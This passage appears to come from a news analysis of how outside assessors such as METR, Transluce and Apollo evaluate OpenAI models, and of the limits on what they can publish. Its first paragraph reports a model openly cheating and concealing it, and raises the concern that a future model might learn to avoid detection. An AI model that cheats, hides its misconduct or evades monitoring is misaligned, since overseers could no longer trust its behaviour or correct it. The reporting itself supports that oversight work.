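In the same evaluation, METR found the model's open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it could have learned to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable, but it means that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle the matter, whatever the result. METR says settling it would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

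Embedded assessors have more of that access, but Transluce can't publish what it finds about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Those models, which were the subject of METR's report in the spring, may include the company's most capable ones. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee's tip can guide Apollo's investigation, but it can't serve as evidence by itself. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

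OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of the principles it announced in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which criminals could copy, but less sense for a flawed argument or a missed approval. Publishing those doesn't help anyone attack the system, so a delay mainly lets the company announce the fix along with the problem.

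Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see what the public can't. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Both Transluce and Apollo announced their assessments before starting work, which makes the assessments harder to drop quietly, because outsiders will know to ask why if a report never appears.
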